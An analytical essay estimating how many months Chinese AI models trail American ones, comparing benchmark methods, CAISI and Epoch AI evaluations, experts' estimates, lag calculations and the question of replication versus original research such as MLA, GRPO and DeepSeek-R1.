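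Epoch AI calculates its ECI with a related method, but fits the equation to whole-benchmark scores, whereas CAISI fits it to individual tasks. Epoch AI also gives each benchmark its own slope, α (alpha), so the equation becomes p = σ(α(θ − δ)). On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in ability produces a large difference in score. Because the slope varies, one point on the ECI doesn't correspond to a fixed ratio of odds. Epoch AI combines its own test runs with results from other organisations, while CAISI runs every test itself, with the same agent software and the same limits on how much text a model may process.

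Both methods estimate a single ability for each model, which works well if models that are better at mathematics are also better at everything else. Chinese models don't fit this pattern very well, because they are close to American models in mathematics but much further behind in cyber tasks. Their overall score therefore depends on how much of each the test suite contains. Neither method corrects for bad data, so if a developer has inflated its model's scores by training on the test questions, the model's estimated ability will be inflated too.

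### Government tests with private questions

Training on test questions, or on close copies of them, is known as contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect training data from the internet, where public benchmarks circulate. A developer can also tune a model towards the skills that popular benchmarks reward. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Kimi K3's benchmark results exceptionally strong in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), but he thought the model was brittle in a way that suggested such tuning. Anthropic competes with Kimi's developer, Moonshot, so Clark is not a neutral witness. Semafor's opinion article *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compared benchmarks in general to take-home tests, which are fairly easy to cheat on.

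Another problem with developers' own scores is that the developer chooses which tests to publish and how to run them. Developers do sometimes concede that they are behind, as Moonshot did when it said that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But an outside tester can provide a better check by using questions that no developer has seen, as CAISI has done for several Chinese models since 2025.

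CAISI's first evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025 by NIST, which houses CAISI, reports that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The difference was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more. Thirteen of the benchmarks measured performance. The evaluation also covered security and political censorship, which matter to customers but have little to do with whether the models are equally capable.

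In December 2025, CAISI reported that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had become the most capable Chinese model, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. It scored slightly higher than GPT-5 on one mathematics test (93.1% to 91.8%) but much lower on Cybench, a cybersecurity test (40.0% to 73.5%).

The next evaluation, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced the most widely cited result. DeepSeek's own data placed V4 about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then roughly two months old, but CAISI (2026) found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. An eight-month gap is close to Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months. Using DeepSeek's figures instead shrinks the American lead by three-quarters.

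CAISI put V4 at 800 points on its scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If GPT-5.5 has a 90% chance of solving a task, its odds are 9 to 1, and dividing by 14 gives V4 odds of about 0.64 to 1, or a 39% chance. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 would succeed about 7% of the time. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, V4 would succeed about 88% of the time, so a test made up of such tasks would make the two models look similar.

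Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the factor lies between about 11 and 18. By the same calculation, V4 has about a third of the odds of Opus 4.6, which scored 999 points and was one of the models V4 matched in DeepSeek's data.

The estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by about six months comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, while GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

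The individual scores from the two assessments show where the gap is:

| Test | Subject | Questions | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | Public | 99% | 96% | 98% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | Public | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | Public | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | Public | 71% | 32% | 39% |
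| PortBench | Software | Private | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | Semi-private | 79% | 46% | No score |

Comparing the two software tests is more informative than looking only at the mathematics rows, which would lead a forecaster to conclude that China had caught up. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public software test and by 34 on the private one. Contamination could explain some of that difference, but so could the tasks, because fixing a reported fault in an existing program is a different job from rewriting a whole program in another language.

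On the three tests with the widest gaps, GPT-5.5's odds of success were only about four to five times V4's, well below the overall factor of 14. That factor applies to a single task of a given difficulty, while a benchmark score averages over many tasks, including some that both models solve and some that neither can, which narrows the gap between their scores.

Kimi K3 has received a narrower examination. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 did not reach the most severe level of attack in any of the test's 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models reached it in 20 on average. In a simulated exercise with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while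 the best two models completed it in six and seven.

The institutes called these results preliminary, and they estimated K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which made it less certain than other models' scores. Even a standard test can produce different scores for the same model. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's July report and 24% in the joint assessment two weeks later. More importantly, neither institute's cyber results are enough for an overall comparison, because K3 could be seriously behind in cyber and still come close to the best American models in most office work.

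### The dispute over CAISI's results

Critics object that outsiders can't repeat tests whose questions are private, and that CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the outcome. When NIST published the first DeepSeek evaluation, it quoted Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind" and that this showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. It also noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a roughly constant one.

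According to its report on V4, CAISI committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model correctly.

Both replies help, but neither is conclusive. Fixing the tests in advance prevents selection after the results are in, but it doesn't make the original choice neutral. CAISI weighted five subjects equally, including cyber, one of V4's weakest. V4 would probably have scored higher on a suite without cyber tasks, even one also fixed in advance. Reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score shows that the model was answering questions normally, but it is much weaker evidence about performance on long tasks that require tools, where results depend on the surrounding software and on how much text the model may process. CAISI noted that its SWE-Bench Verified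 scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' for reasons of this kind.

Such choices can have a large effect. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. CAISI was evidently willing to use settings that favoured the Chinese model. It also ran several American models with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. That is a sensible way to compare capabilities, but ordinary customers get versions that may refuse some of the tasks.

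The complaint about private questions is weakened by the fact that V4's widest gap in the table was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI describes as public. V4 also did badly on the private PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation rather than the government. The CTF-Archive-Diamond result is open to a different objection, because CAISI ran only some of the tasks on V4 and estimated the 32% from those.

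A lag of eight months in April 2026 can be consistent with either a steady gap or a widening one. CAISI's next result, a lag of six months for GLM-5.2, was better for China, and an agency determined to show the gap widening would have had no reason to publish it. But the two figures aren't fully comparable. V4's evaluation included abstract reasoning, in which V4 did poorly, and the results for GLM-5.2 did not, so some of the apparent improvement may come from leaving out that subject.

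For a forecast, it is most reasonable to treat CAISI's estimate of the lag as serious but probably somewhat too high, because of its choice of subjects, and developers' claims as a lower limit. For V4, this puts the lag between two and eight months, and considerably nearer to eight. A question that needs a result by a certain date shouldn't depend on CAISI alone, because the centre chooses which models to test and may test only part of what they can do, as with Kimi K3.

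### What officials, scholars and company leaders have said

Many people base their view of the gap on statements by prominent figures, who tend to give it in months but rarely say which capability or American model they mean.

Before the summer of 2026, the usual estimate was that Chinese models were at least six months behind American ones. Chen described this as a consensus among Western analysts, which GLM-5.2's strong results then undermined. Axios gave the range that had reassured American AI leaders and policymakers as six to 12 months. In June, David Sacks put the gap at six to nine months.

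Kimi K3 moved some of these estimates, but by less than the headlines suggested. Semafor's columnist summed up early technical opinion as "meh". In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the model at least four months behind the best closed models, with a median guess of six. He expected it to do worse in practical use than on benchmarks, and noted that its published scores came from running it at maximum effort, which typically took far more text per task than its American rivals needed. He also reported that its preliminary, unofficial ECI score was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that score is right, K3 was a normal step forward that attracted unusual attention.

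Estimates still varied in the autumn. In September, the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 carried a translation (*美方报告称中国先进AI系统威胁美国国家安全*, 2026) of a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that put China three to 12 months behind. Tom's Hardware cited Mozilla's estimate from the same month of a three-to-six-month lag for open-weight models, and added in November that tighter limits on chips and distillation could increase the lag to nine months.

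A range of three to 12 months is too wide to answer the question. With a three-month lag, a Chinese model would come close to meeting the middle wording, which allows 90 days. With a 12-month lag, China would need the whole year to reach even the January leader. Mowshowitz's view that K3 is at least four months behind is more useful, because a lag that long clearly fails the middle wording.

The speakers' interests differ. Lutnick was praising American dominance and warning customers away from DeepSeek, so a large gap suited him. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) wanted Congress to act against Chinese models, and stressed their "near-frontier performance" in its joint report in November. It also argued that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models. That claim matters for policy, but is irrelevant to a question only about how well the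 models perform.

Qian thinks much of the disagreement isn't about capability. She says people confuse the performance of the best models with other Chinese advantages, real or supposed, and mistake ambitions for achievements or single examples for the whole field. She quotes Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, arguing that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow AI development. Anyone who accepts this argument has a practical reason to care about the exact size of the lead, but also a reason to keep seeing it as too small.

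Averaging these speakers' estimates would give a false impression of precision, because the speakers were not selected as a sample and the press is more likely to quote a striking opinion than a dull one. If a panel decides the question, each member should name the American model they consider equal to China's best and the date it came out. Those two answers give the lag in months, which other people can check.

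## Turning a score gap into a number of months

A judge can estimate China's lag by matching its best model with an earlier American one and subtracting the release dates. The result depends on how the judge matches them, because models rarely have equal scores and the frontier moves in jumps. On Epoch AI's scores for December 2025, one reasonable method puts China about four months behind and another about eight.

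### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking lag is how long ago American models first reached the best Chinese model's current capability. The forward-looking lag is how long a Chinese model takes to reach the current American frontier. scaling01 (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people who quote a gap usually mean the backward-looking lag. That lag can be calculated from past dates alone, while the forward-looking lag is normally a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and the pace of research.

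The two lags are equal if both countries improve at the same steady speed, but they differ when the leader speeds up. Suppose that on 1 January America has 150 points and China has 145, and that each has been gaining 10 points a year. America then starts gaining 20 points a year, while China continues at 10.

| Date | America | China | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
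| 1 January | 150 | 145 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1 July | 160 | 150 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 1 January, a year later | 170 | 155 | 9 months | 18 months |

The backward-looking lag is roughly the score gap divided by the leader's recent speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's future speed. In July, the gap is 10 points. The American frontier has been gaining 20 points a year, so the backward-looking lag is still six months, but China will gain only 10 points a year, so it now needs a year to reach the American frontier.

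80,000 Hours uses past American scores to estimate that China is six and a half months behind, then tells readers to expect today's American capabilities from China about six months from now. It doesn't say that these are two different lags. The forecast is right only if China improves over the next half-year about as fast as America did over the last one.

A forecaster needs the forward-looking lag for the loose wording, because that wording sets a fixed target on 1 January. For the middle wording, the forecaster needs the backward-looking lag, which can be at most 90 days.

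### From a table of scores to a lag

To find the backward-looking lag on a given day:

1. List each country's models by release date, and keep only those that set a new national record.
2. Take the highest Chinese score on that day, and find the American records just below and just above it.
3. Count the time from each of those two American releases to the chosen day. The two results form a bracket.
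4. For a single number, interpolate between the two American dates according to where the Chinese score falls between the two American scores.

In Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.60. The closest American score is 144.92, for OpenAI's o4-mini, which was released on 16 April 2025, 229 days (about seven and a half months) earlier.

However, o4-mini never held the American record, because OpenAI released the stronger o3, with 146.76 points, on the same day. The record just above V3.2 is o3's, which gives the same 7.5 months. The record just below is that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 144.03 points and was released on 25 March 2025, 251 days before V3.2. The lag is therefore between 7.5 and 8.2 months.

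To interpolate, we first work out how far V3.2 was between the two American scores:

(144.60 − 144.03) / (146.76 − 144.03) = 0.21

The two American releases were 22 days apart, and 21% of that is about five days. An imaginary American model with exactly V3.2's score would therefore have come out around 30 March, which makes the lag 8.1 months.

When a Chinese model's score falls between those of two successive American models, counting from the release of the higher-scoring one makes the lag too short, because the American frontier was already ahead of the Chinese score by then. Counting from the lower-scoring one makes it too long. Interpolating between the two dates assumes that American capability rose smoothly, although users saw no improvement until the second release.

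The choice hardly matters for V3.2, but it matters a lot when the American frontier has just made a big jump. DeepSeek's R1 (139.33 points, 20 January 2025) fell between o1-mini (136.44, 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.28, 17 December 2024). Its lag could correctly be reported as 1.1 months counting from o1, 4.3 months counting from o1-mini, or 2.7 months by interpolation.

Another method is to fit a trend line to each country's records and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. Scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but he concedes that the result depends on the type of curve and that a fitted line can hide a break in the trend.

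We can test this on Epoch's table. A line through eight American records, from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, rises by 13.3 points a year. A line through seven Chinese records, from Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024 to Qwen3-Max a year later, rises by 14.9 points a year. On 1 December 2025, the lines are 3.9 months apart horizontally, about half of what the bracket gives.

The Chinese line is too high at that point. It stands at 149.4 points on 1 December, about four points above any score a Chinese model had reached. The fit includes only record-setting models, so the line keeps climbing even though China's record had barely moved since July. The Chinese slope also depends heavily on Qwen2.5-72B, the oldest of the seven models. Leaving it out lowers the slope to 11.5 points a year, which means China is falling behind rather than catching up, and raises the lag to 5.3 months.

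A bracket is better for settling a question about a particular day, while trend lines are more useful for predicting, provided the forecaster tries several sets of models.

### Uncertain scores and disputed dates

Epoch AI gives V3.2 an uncertainty interval of 140.97 to 147.18 points. Repeating the calculation with each end of the interval changes the answer by months:

| Score used for V3.2 | American records below and above | Bracket | Interpolated lag |
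|---|---|---|---|
| 140.97, low end | o1-mini and o1 | 11.5 to 14.6 months | 12.2 months |
| 144.60, central estimate | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 | 7.5 to 8.2 months | 8.1 months |
| 147.18, high end | o3 and Grok 4 | 4.8 to 7.5 months | 5.8 months |

The bracket of 7.5 to 8.2 months reflects only the time between two American releases. It leaves out the uncertainty in V3.2's score, which is much larger. The American scores are also uncertain, with o3's interval running from 144.48 to 148.80. We can't simply add these errors together, because they are probably partly shared. A misleading benchmark, for example, may raise or lower the scores of both countries' models.

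Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking had already scored 0.66 points higher than V3.2, reaching 145.26 on 25 July 2025. That was 100 days after o3 and 122 days after Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Qwen was 3.3 to 4.0 months behind at release, less than half V3.2's lag in December. The 0.66-point difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in either Chinese model's score, and almost all of the difference in lag comes from the 129 days between their releases.

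Both lags are correct for their models. But for China as a whole on 1 December, step 2 requires the best Chinese score, which was Qwen3-Max's 145.28. That score falls between the same two American records as V3.2's score, so the lag is again between 7.5 and 8.2 months.

The American model's date can also be disputed. Epoch AI's table dates o3 both to 20 December 2024, when OpenAI published o3's results, and to 16 April 2025, when it released the model. Counting from the December date would put V3.2 more than 11 months behind. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview also has two possible dates, since scaling01 reports that employees had access from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the launch on 7 April. ChinaTalk's extra two months allow for such delays, so they should be added to the lag only when the question includes unreleased models.

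Scores must also come from the same edition of the table. In a later edition, Epoch AI raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 144.03 to 144.63 points and moved its date from 25 to 31 March. Comparing V3.2's old score with the new American scores would put it just below Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of just above. The next record down is o1, so the mismatch alone would change the bracket to 8.0 to 11.5 months.

### Why the lag grows between releases

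Until a better Chinese model appears, the American models just above and just below China's best score stay the same, so the lag grows by a month each month. This is how the lag grew from 3.3 months for Alibaba in July to 7.5 months for China in December.

The release of a new American model does not affect the backward-looking lag. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, the American lead over Qwen3-Max grew from about 5 points to almost 9. The backward-looking lag grew by one day, as it would have without the release, but the forward-looking lag grew because China now had a higher score to reach.

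For this reason, dividing a score gap by the frontier's average rate of progress can give the wrong number of months. Epoch AI found an 8-point gap between open-weight and closed models in 2026. At 14 points a year, that gap would equal almost seven months, but Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months.

Suppose that Chinese companies set a new record every four months, and that each record-setting model is four months behind at release. The lag then grows from four months to eight before each new record, drops back to four, and averages six. If a question only requires the lag to be short enough on any one day in the year, the answer depends on the four-month lows.

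Epoch AI's seven-month average accounts for this cycle, because Epoch measured the lag on every day of the series. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest at the start, because GPT-4 appeared in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024. When the series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3.

Epoch treats scores within one point of each other as equal. It also leaves out each country's first record, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because neither was likely at the true frontier.

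Epoch describes the lag as the time since the leading American model was last "the same or worse" than China's best. Taken literally, this would count from when the Americans pulled ahead and put R1 about one month behind in January 2025, which doesn't fit a minimum lag of four months. Epoch most probably counts from the release of the lower-scoring American model, which gives 4.3 months for R1 and 4.0 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking.

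The middle wording uses the higher-scoring American model, which gives a shorter lag. Even so, Qwen3-235B-Thinking would have missed that wording's 90-day limit by ten days.

The seven-month average is a useful summary of three years, but it doesn't measure the gap today because it gives every day equal weight, including the long wait for a Chinese model to pass GPT-4. ChinaTalk relies on the average for its estimate that China was six to seven months behind in December 2026. A forecaster should look for a more recent measurement before using the average as a starting point.

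### Recent measurements and what they cover

The choice of test can change the estimated lag by as much as the choice of method. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reported in June 2026 that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on Artificial Analysis' tests. CAISI later estimated that it was about six months behind. The article also described an analysis from before GLM-5.2's release, in which Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones.

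CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro also falls within Ihle's private range. In *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001 estimated a lag of six to nine months from a chart that ends with V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. The slopes for the two countries looked similar, so he saw little sign that China was catching up. This is one person's reading of a chart, and it probably draws on the same scores as CAISI's estimate, so it should not count as separate confirmation.

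In late November, Tom's Hardware wrote that an Epoch AI report had found a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The source appears to be Barry's analysis for Epoch, whose finding is much narrower. GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch's Cyber ECI, an index of cyber capabilities, and its score matched the closed-weight frontier's from six to seven months earlier.

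Barry's result therefore covers one subject, not general intelligence. It also matches GLM-5.3 with the frontier of six or seven months earlier, so it doesn't measure the gap between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. Chinese models have tended to do worse in cyber than in other subjects, so GLM-5.3's overall lag may well be shorter. But according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, the model is probably narrower than the leading Claude and GPT models, so its lag could be longer on tasks outside its strengths.

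Tom's Hardware added that the gap had probably widened since Claude Fable 5.2 was released. If Fable 5.2 is stronger in cyber, the score gap and the forward-looking lag have probably both grown. But the six-to-seven-month figure is a backward-looking lag, which can grow only as time passes.

### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within about a day scaling01 had calculated its lag on two indexes:

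| Method | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Preliminary ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Interpolation | 1.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

On the Artificial Analysis index, the bracket runs from 37 to 49 days, because Claude Fable 5 came out 37 days before Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before it. GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked above Kimi K3 and came out only seven days before Kimi K3, but it doesn't shorten the lag because Fable 5 already held the record.

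The two indexes differ by almost four months because they test different things. Scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability, since 58% of its weight was on agent tasks and fairly short coding problems. Those were among Kimi K3's strengths. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing efficient code for AI chips, so it had no lag there, but on FrontierMath it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model.

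The ECI figure is less certain than it appears in the table. At first, scaling01 estimated Kimi K3's ECI at 158.33 points from its Artificial Analysis score. He lowered this to 155.53 after combining Epoch AI's first test results with Moonshot's own figures. At 14 points a year, that 2.8-point revision equals 2.4 months, far more than the width of his bracket.

The score of 155.53 was just above that of GPT-5.3-Codex, from early February, and below that of GPT-5.4 Pro, from early March. Its 90% interval is 153.87 to 158.21. At the same rate of 14 points a year, that interval corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months, around the estimate of 5.3 months.

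Because 155.53 is preliminary, a forecaster should replace it with a complete Epoch score if one exists. The lag changes by about 26 days per point, falling as the score rises, so a final score of 157.5 would reduce it to about 3.6 months. Finding the bracket again in the new edition of the table is safer, though, since Epoch may also have revised the American scores.

For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 estimated when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview's score, which he put at 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. His Chinese trend line reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's launch. Three of those months had passed when he wrote, leaving almost eight. A forward-looking lag is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it starts from the American release or from today.

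His 90% range for the arrival date is 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027, or about 9 to 14 months after the launch. That range treats the score of 161 as exact, although the score has an interval of 158 to 166. Allowing for that uncertainty would widen the range considerably.

He also fitted separate lines to individual companies. Moonshot's reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December. These dates are inconsistent with the national forecast, because China cannot reach a score later than its fastest company does. The company lines depend on fewer models, and scaling01 says that picking the two fastest-growing companies may bias the comparison. The difference of two and a half months is a fair indication of how much the forecast depends on the choice of line.

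Whether China will take the lead is even more uncertain. scaling01's trend lines cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on the ECI. A single model can also change a trend considerably. Anthropic's rate of improvement is 25 ECI points a year with Mythos Preview and 18 without it.

Mythos Preview also accounts for most of the difference between Kimi K3's backward-looking lag of about five months and the projected lag of 11 months. The American frontier rose from roughly Kimi K3's level to 161 points in two months, between the releases of GPT-5.3-Codex in early February and Mythos Preview in early April. On scaling01's trend line for China, Chinese models would need almost eight months from July to make the same gain.

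## Separating replication from original research

Scaling01's estimate of Kimi K3's lag would be the same whether Moonshot had invented every method it used, taken them all from papers, or trained the model on Claude's answers. Benchmark scores measure how well a model performs, which is enough to judge whether Chinese models are comparable to American ones. Judging whether Chinese research is comparable requires other evidence, and the two judgments can differ in the same year.

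### Four meanings of "replication"

Replication means reaching a capability that another developer has already shown, whatever the method. The simplest method is to re-implement a published technique, as Moonshot did in 2025 when it built Kimi K2 with an attention design that DeepSeek had described the year before. This work can start the day the paper appears and requires no access to another developer's model.

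A developer can also reach the same result by its own method, and must do so when the leader announces a result but keeps the method secret. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outline of AlphaFold 2's design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. Knowing that something is possible helps rivals a great deal, because they can then risk more money and time on it.

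Another route is distillation. In the strict sense, a weaker "student" model learns from the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next word. Customers of a closed model usually see only the finished text, so what people call distillation from Claude or GPT is a cruder version of this technique.

Finally, some people call it replication when a company releases an open version of something that others keep closed. Such a release doesn't always mean the company was catching up. OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024 and published the weights of one, gpt-oss-120b, a year later.

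A forecaster needs to know which of these a source means, because they take different amounts of time. Other developers can try a published method within weeks, but they have to rediscover a secret one. Distillation can't begin until the stronger model is available.

### Who was first, and whose methods spread

One test of originality is whether a developer was the first to show a capability. Another is whether other developers adopted its methods.

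Chinese developers have not passed the first test on the ECI, where American models have set every record since 2023. In a later edition of Epoch AI's table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scores 159.35, while Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in the same week of April 2026, scores 151.60.

An ECI record shows a higher level of ability, which isn't quite the same as a new kind. But the most important new kind in this period, reasoning before answering, also came from OpenAI. Kimi K3's first place for front-end code on Arena is weak evidence of originality by this test, because many models could already build web pages and voters preferred K3's.

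The second test is kinder to China. Epoch AI names two DeepSeek methods, MLA and GRPO, as signs of great research taste.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory a language model uses. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its attention mechanism uses the earlier tokens to produce each new one. To avoid repeating calculations, the model stores some numbers for every earlier token, and with long documents this store fills much of a chip's memory. MLA compresses the numbers into a much shorter list. When DeepSeek published the method in May 2024, it reported that the store was 93.3% smaller than in its previous large model, so the same memory could handle about 15 times as much text.

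GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. OpenAI's PPO, a widely used method from 2017, normally trains a second model to estimate how well the first one should be expected to do. DeepSeek's GRPO, from February 2024, drops the second model and compares several answers to the same problem with each other:

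A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the reward for one answer, m is the average reward in the group and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem four times and is right once. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then shifts the model towards the right answer. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem.

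Developers outside China adopted GRPO quickly. The French company Mistral used a modified version for its Magistral reasoning models in June 2025, and the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on it for Olmo 3 that November.

Moonshot's best-known contribution concerns the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, and his collaborators introduced an optimiser called Muon in late 2024 and tried it on small models. In February 2025 Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, showed how to adapt Muon to much larger models and reported that it needed about half the training compute of the standard optimiser, AdamW. Moonshot then added a safeguard against sudden instability and trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. PyTorch, a software library that began at Meta, now includes Muon, with Moonshot's adjustment as an option. Crediting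 Muon to either the United States or China alone would be misleading.

None of this shows that Chinese research is level with American research. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer (the design behind nearly all language models), scaling laws and reasoning models came from Google and OpenAI, which have far more compute than Chinese developers. Developers need compute to test ideas as well as to train the final model, and Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together. A shortage of compute may also push researchers towards methods that save resources. MLA and GRPO both save resources, which fits this explanation well.

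### Liang Wenfeng on imitation

In a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the real gap between Chinese and American AI was the difference between imitation and originality, rather than the one or two years often cited. He thought China would always be a follower unless that changed.

He said Chinese companies had spent decades making money from applications of other people's inventions. He considered copying the design of Meta's Llama models a reasonable way to launch a product quickly, but DeepSeek was aiming for general intelligence, which required more efficient designs. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result, because weaker model design and training doubled the requirement and less efficient use of data doubled it again. He thought China was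 short of confidence, and of experience in organising talented people, more than of money.

Liang had an interest in presenting DeepSeek as the exception, but his point matters for a forecast because a pure imitator could stay six months behind indefinitely and never lead. A steady lag doesn't prove imitation, though. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag to China's shortage of compute, which has also stayed roughly the same. A highly original laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute might lag just as steadily.

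### DeepSeek-R1 as the hard case

DeepSeek released R1 about four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models. OpenAI had said it used reinforcement learning but had not published the recipe, and it hid the models' raw reasoning from users. R1 therefore fails the first test of originality.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct answers in the required format and trained the model on those rewards with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, without showing it any worked solutions. R1-Zero's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages, so to make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand readable examples. It then alternated further reinforcement learning with training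 on about 800,000 selected answers.

DeepSeek published this recipe along with the model's weights, so others could build on it immediately. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. Because Chen works for a competitor, his statement is good evidence that DeepSeek did more than copy. Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week, so more than one Chinese laboratory had worked out how to build one.

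With R1, DeepSeek replicated o1's capability using its own method and published original research. OpenAI almost certainly had a working method first, but DeepSeek was the first to publish a detailed one that reached o1's level.

American agencies later alleged that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since late 2024, which would include the weeks before R1's release. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers at the journal *Nature*, which published the R1 paper in 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model's training data came from the web and so probably contained text written by other AI models. Their statement does not rule out all distillation. Even if the allegation is true, it wouldn't explain R1-Zero's gains, which came from training on problems with checkable answers.

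### The gap between open and closed models

Much of the evidence about followers compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of which country they come from. Epoch AI found that from January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were three months behind on average, or about 7 ECI points. Since January 2026 the gap has been four months and 8 points, which looks like a slight widening.

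The increase in points is not meaningful, however, because the two figures come from different editions of the table. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, for example, are 5.8 points apart in the earlier edition but 2.7 in the later one. The figures in months are easier to compare, although they also depend on the edition.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open models were catching up in cyber capabilities. Clark quotes its estimate that they trailed by six to ten months through most of 2025 and by four to seven months in mid-2026. On 70 tests of specific skills, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, a model 4.3 months older. On a simulated attack that required many successive steps, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. A forecaster who used only the short tests would underestimate the gap on the longer task by more than two months.

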